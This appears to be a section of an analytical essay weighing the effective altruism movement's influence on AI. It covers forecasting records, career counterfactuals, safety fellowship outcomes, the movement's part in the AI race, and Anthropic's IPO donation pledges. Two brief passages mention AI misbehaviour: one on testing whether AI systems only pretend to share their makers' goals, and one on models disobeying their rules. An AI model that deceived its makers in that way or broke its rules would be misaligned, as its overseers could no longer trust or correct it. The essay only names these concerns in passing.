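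Ord's example is encouraging, because people who only want to win an argument rarely strengthen the other side's case. The rest is weaker evidence, because the blogger works among the people being praised, and clever colleagues who check each other's work thoroughly can still miss an assumption they all share.

Some of the community's habits keep outsiders from pointing out such assumptions. Transformer reports that David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish through the usual academic channels. One answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Academics who study language models complain that newcomers from AI safety rediscover methods that already exist. The researchers say academic publishing is too slow, since even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a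 paper, and by then a finding about the newest models may be out of date.

The movement's response to Matthews in 2015 was mixed too. *Effective altruism is a big tent*, by staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, called his article well worth reading, accepted some truth in his charge of self-congratulation, and insisted that poverty was not a rounding error. But the conference he covered had been on the record for journalists, and Matthews says later ones were not, because of his coverage.

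Selective memory also makes any group that has had a success look better than it was. Matthews admits he doesn't remember everyone he met in 2015. The three he names are Chris Olah, who helped found the study of what happens inside AI models, Amanda Askell, who shapes Claude's character, and Buck Shlegeris, who started a safety research organisation. He had less reason to remember anyone whose bet on AI came to nothing. The same thing happens with whole movements. If a hundred small groups each stake everything on a different technology with a 5 percent chance of taking off, about five will be right by luck, and admirers will credit them with foresight.

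### Right for the right reasons

A correct belief can come from a poor method. Suppose AI was going to advance fast, and a careful community had an 80 percent chance of predicting this, while a community that gets excited about every dramatic technology had a 95 percent chance. A successful prediction would then be slight evidence that the community was the excitable kind. Telling the two apart requires looking at technologies that disappointed, where the excitable community would have been wrong and the careful one would have held back.

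In the tournament, AI experts expected more progress in AI than superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth. Climate experts also expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. So some of the AI experts' advantage may have come from a general tendency to expect a lot of progress in one's own field, which happened to be right for AI. Across all the questions with answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended current trends.

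A long list of successful AI predictions is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the predictions aren't independent. When models improve quickly, scores rise in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so anyone who was generally optimistic about AI progress gets credit several times for the same view. Twenty such successes may be only slightly stronger evidence than two or three.

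In a fair test, effective altruists and people outside the movement with the same education and knowledge of AI would forecast the same questions. Many of the questions should be unrelated to AI, and some should be ones on which the community's usual view is likely to be wrong. Participants would also record their own forecasts before seeing anyone else's, so that researchers could check whether talking to other members made the forecasts more accurate or only more alike. Even then, a difference between the groups might reflect who joins the movement rather than the community's influence, unless researchers also tested people before they joined and again a few years later.

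Nobody has run such a test, but the tournament's next large set of questions, on climate, public health and AI, will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent.

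## Has it led to better careers and donations?

Members who are right about the danger from AI can still choose the wrong job. How much good someone does in a job depends on what would have happened without them, which effective altruists call the counterfactual. Someone else might have done the job almost as well, or the member might have done more good in a different one.

### When a true belief leads to the wrong job

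Suppose Nina takes an AI safety job and does 100 units of good in it, while the runner-up would have done 95. Nina adds only 5 units in that job, but the runner-up does 30 units of good in other work, so the total gain is 35. If Nina would have added 40 at a malaria charity, she should have gone there, even though she does more than twice as much good directly in the AI job. But if the runner-up would have done only 40 in the AI job, the gain from Nina taking it is 90, so she was right to take it.

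The gap between the person chosen and the next candidate may be larger for senior jobs than for entry-level training. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, some vacancies draw hundreds of applicants but few who have what the employer needs, so the best candidate is often well ahead of the next. MATS, an entry-level training program, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort and made about 120 offers, so the last person admitted is unlikely to be much better than the first person rejected.

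Newcomers also crowd into research. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that AI safety programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows for other roles. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds a good supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Anyone able to help run it would probably have done more good that way than by applying for the fellowship. But employers have a reason to favour researchers. One person who hires for AI safety argued that a researcher can learn to manage people, but a manager without technical training may never learn enough to set priorities.

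Crowding in AI safety also harms the people who don't get in. One graduate of a selective fellowship for school students spent the next six months reading career advice and applying to programmes without success. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes candidates who eventually settle in other fields because they need a job. However dangerous AI is, someone who leaves a malaria career for AI safety and ends up in another field has helped neither cause.

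Some of the successful career moves relied on a skill or an idea that was rare in the field. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes Marius, who was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. After taking part in MATS in 2023, he concluded that nobody was testing whether AI systems only pretend to share their makers' goals, and he started Apollo Research. Aric, who had acted in film and television, left a 2022 workshop worried about AI but less convinced that theoretical research was the way forward. He now makes videos for 80,000 Hours. A funder's employee chose these examples because the people seemed to be doing valuable work, so the stories don't show how often such moves succeed.

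*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a less certain case. After nearly seven years of research into how dangerous AI might be, he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide what character and rules its Claude models should have. He thought the work suited him unusually well. But he conceded that most of the risk may come from models that disobey their rules, which better rules wouldn't fix. He also worried that Anthropic employs too much of the field's talent, which encourages groupthink and makes people reluctant to criticise the company, and he accepted that joining added to the problem. One reader objected that he could have campaigned for a treaty to restrain AI companies instead. Carlsmith chose not to describe his alternatives in detail, so outsiders can't tell whether he was right to join.

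### What training programmes can take credit for

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of more than 600 people from nine AI safety fellowship programmes and found that around 80 percent still worked in the field, though its author calls the result preliminary. The author later estimated that about 30 of them worked at leading AI companies but not on safety teams. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, MATS has had 446 fellows in four years, and about a tenth of them have co-founded AI safety startups.

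Crediting a programme with these careers requires knowing what its participants would have done without it. People who beat 17 other applicants to a place might well have entered AI safety anyway. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argues that the realistic alternative is poor, because junior researchers would move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He also says that an independent analysis would be better than MATS's own. MATS has the data for a good analysis. It scored its 2026 applicants for empirical research and let about the top 600 through to the final stage, so it could later compare applicants just above the cutoff with those just below it.

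In 2025, 123 former fellows answered a MATS survey, which probably overrepresents the successful ones. 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé and 24 mentioned professional connections. Better skills benefit the field, but a stronger résumé mainly helps one applicant beat another, unless it also helps employers recognise the better candidate.

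80,000 Hours makes a rough estimate of how many careers in AI safety are due to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on the subject with a staff of seven. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. If the courses made each of those 1,000 people 10 percentage points more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of about 100 careers. The 10-point figure is a guess, and the result would be 20 careers at 2 points or 500 at 50. If funding limits the number of jobs, some of those recruits took places that others would have filled.

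The best evidence that outreach changes careers at all is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, which asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60 percent named a programme or organisation that its capacity-building team funded. A quarter named a university group, and a fifth named 80,000 Hours. The sample didn't include people who considered the field and went elsewhere, and the survey didn't establish that the careers people chose were better than the ones they gave up.

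A few MATS trainees end up making AI more capable. In the 2024 *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three alumni described their work that way, and MATS later reported one such job for every eight in safety. One defender of the programme responded with a hypothetical example in which 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe. Adding 500 people to each group would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. But if the extra 500 people working on capability bring dangerous AI forward, everyone working on safety has less time, and the danger could grow even though the ratio improves.

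### Would it have happened anyway?

According to 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025. When Matthews wrote in 2026 that he had been wrong about AI, his readers argued over how much of this growth the movement had caused and whether it had helped.

One of them, who had started as a researcher at Giving What We Can, had opposed 80,000 Hours' growing focus on AI but now thought much of that opposition was mistaken. This reader credited effective altruists with more and better-staffed government safety institutes, and with independent evaluators such as METR, training programmes and policy advocacy. Much of this work had depended on people willing to take lower-paid or less glamorous jobs.

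A sceptic doubted that this work had changed much. *2001* and *The Terminator* made dangerous machines a familiar idea decades ago. Companies have to understand and control their products to sell them. Australia's government might have considered an AI safety institute anyway, since it has stressed deepfakes and jobs more than extinction in its statements.

Research inside companies should be compared with what firms do when only their customers demand it. Another reader counted citations of each company's recent interpretability papers and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, with the rest far behind. All of these companies have customers, so commercial demand doesn't explain the gap. But the search was quick, and the companies also differ in size and in how much they publish.

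How much credit the movement deserves for evaluators and government institutes depends on how much later they would have appeared without it. If governments would have set up similar testing two years later, the movement deserves credit for two years of earlier tests and for the expertise people gained. Marius's impression that nobody was doing Apollo's kind of testing in 2023 suggests there was a gap, but nobody knows how long it would have lasted. It is least certain whether any of this has made a catastrophe less likely. A third reader complained that the defender was counting organisations and staff while the sceptic was asking about risk. The defender answered that AI hasn't yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

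### The movement's part in the race

A more serious objection is that people worried about AI helped start the race to build it. One of Matthews's readers, who hadn't studied the history closely, thought early AI safety advocates might have drawn future company leaders to the subject and helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started. If so, the advocates' work could have done more harm than good.

There is some evidence that the movement's ideas contributed to OpenAI's founding. Elon Musk discussed AI takeover with Nick Bostrom and Nate Soares on the main panel at the 2015 EA Global conference, and he helped to found OpenAI that December. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start it. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came only in 2017, so the movement's ideas probably mattered more to the founding than its money did. But Google had bought DeepMind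 in 2014, and other wealthy people had reason to want a competitor. The harm depends on when a well-funded rival would otherwise have appeared, and reasonable estimates could differ by years.

The connection to Anthropic is closer. Dario Amodei joined Giving What We Can as its 43rd member in 2010, while still a student (Takvim, *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu*, 2026). At OpenAI he led the work on GPT-3, which Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) calls the seeds of ChatGPT. He and several colleagues then left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more focus on safety. They have argued that the best way to keep powerful models safe is to develop them first, with safety in mind (Albergotti, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, 2025). That strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the race, which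 it has done. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) puts its third-quarter 2026 revenue at about $17 billion, compared with about $10 billion for OpenAI.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A leading company can set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation, and he felt worse about the world when he imagined it without Anthropic. Imagining that world requires guessing how fast AI would have advanced and how careful companies would have been. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have improved its models just as quickly, so the race would have had one fewer competitor without being much slower. They might also have made OpenAI more careful. Carlsmith made this judgement in late 2025. Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI, so it probably puts more pressure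 on its rivals than it did then.

If the movement did speed up the race, that doesn't mean its members should stop working on AI now. The reader who raised the objection pointed out that the race would go on without them.

### Malaria nets in a short future

The sceptic also thought the movement would have done more good by sticking to malaria nets, cage-free campaigns and donations from high earners, partly because AI had put people off. Whether that is right depends on how large the movement would have been without AI. Some members think they wouldn't have joined if it had neglected their favourite cause, which for some was AI. So the number of recruits that global health lost is unknown.

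Another reader replied that malaria nets look much worse if AI kills everyone within a few years. Someone answered that nets last only about three years, so they protect people before then. But most of the benefit comes later, because estimates of it assume that the children saved live full lives and earn more as adults.

Suppose a child saved by a net today would live another 60 years if AI caused no catastrophe. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years, the child can expect 55 more years, so the net is worth 8 percent less. If the chance is 50 percent, the child can expect 35 years, and the net is worth 42 percent less. That is like raising the cost of saving a life from $5,000 to about $8,600. The change matters, but it is small compared with the hundredfold range for the value of AI work in the surveys that Clatterbuck cites. Nets become a poor choice only if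 catastrophe is both very likely and very near. Cage-free campaigns are more vulnerable to an early catastrophe, since a company's promise to change by a certain date achieves nothing if humanity ends first.

AI might instead make everyone rich. That would weaken the case for charity that raises incomes slowly, but it would strengthen the case for saving lives now, because a child who dies of malaria this year would miss that future.

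### Money promised and money given

Global health may gain from AI through the wealth of Anthropic's founders and staff. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares. About half of the staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company adds one or three shares for each share they pledge, depending on how long they have worked there. Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund.

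The value of these promises depends on the share price. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026) records a low of $73.85 on 25 November, and the price closed at $126 on 4 December. The table applies both prices to the share numbers and estimates reported in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

| Promise | At $73.85 a share | At $126 a share |
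|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $100 billion | $170 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $63 billion | $107 billion |
| Company's match for staff pledges | $41 billion | $70 billion |
| Staff pledges | $18 billion | $31 billion |

The total rose from about $220 billion to nearly $380 billion in nine days. In January, when Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder's wealth, the founders' pledge was worth about $21 billion.

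Very little of this money has reached charities. The Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares, but Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for giving the money away. In its stock market filing, Anthropic calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Founders may have to wait up to a year to sell, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Employees can also put shares in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay anything out in a given year.

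Canelakes lists Anthropic's separate commitments: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, of which the first $500,000 has gone out. Another $40 million went to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of these commitments is for global health.

Earlier promises by billionaires are a reason for caution. The original American signatories of the Giving Pledge promised to give away at least half of their wealth. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites a report that their combined wealth grew by 283 percent in 15 years and that much of what they gave went to private foundations. Anthropic's donors may do better. At least 50 current and former staff have taken the 10 percent pledge, and Amodei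 took it more than a decade before he was rich, so the movement probably influenced how much some of them intend to give.

It is harder to predict where the money will go. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports that interviews with employees and institutions suggest much of it will go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. Takvim reports that some staff are interested in animal welfare. If AI safety groups come to depend on Anthropic's wealth, they will have a reason not to criticise the company. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing for larger donations by arranging a supply of the mobile phones recipients need.

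At December's price, a tenth of the founders' pledge would be worth $17 billion. If that went to charities that save a life for $5,000, it would save 3.4 million lives. Spread over ten years, it would be $1.7 billion a year, about four times what GiveWell directed in its 2025 reporting year. If that much new money doubled the cost of saving a life, it would save 1.7 million lives.

People who credit the movement with this money because it inspired Anthropic's founders to start the company also have to count the company's part in the AI race. With 8 billion people alive, saving 3.4 million lives is equivalent to lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. If Anthropic raised that chance by more than this, the harm would outweigh the lives saved, and if it lowered the chance by the same amount, the benefit would double. Nobody can estimate Anthropic's effect on the risk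 that precisely. People who think the company would have existed anyway can credit the movement only with making Anthropic's founders and staff more generous or better at choosing where to give.
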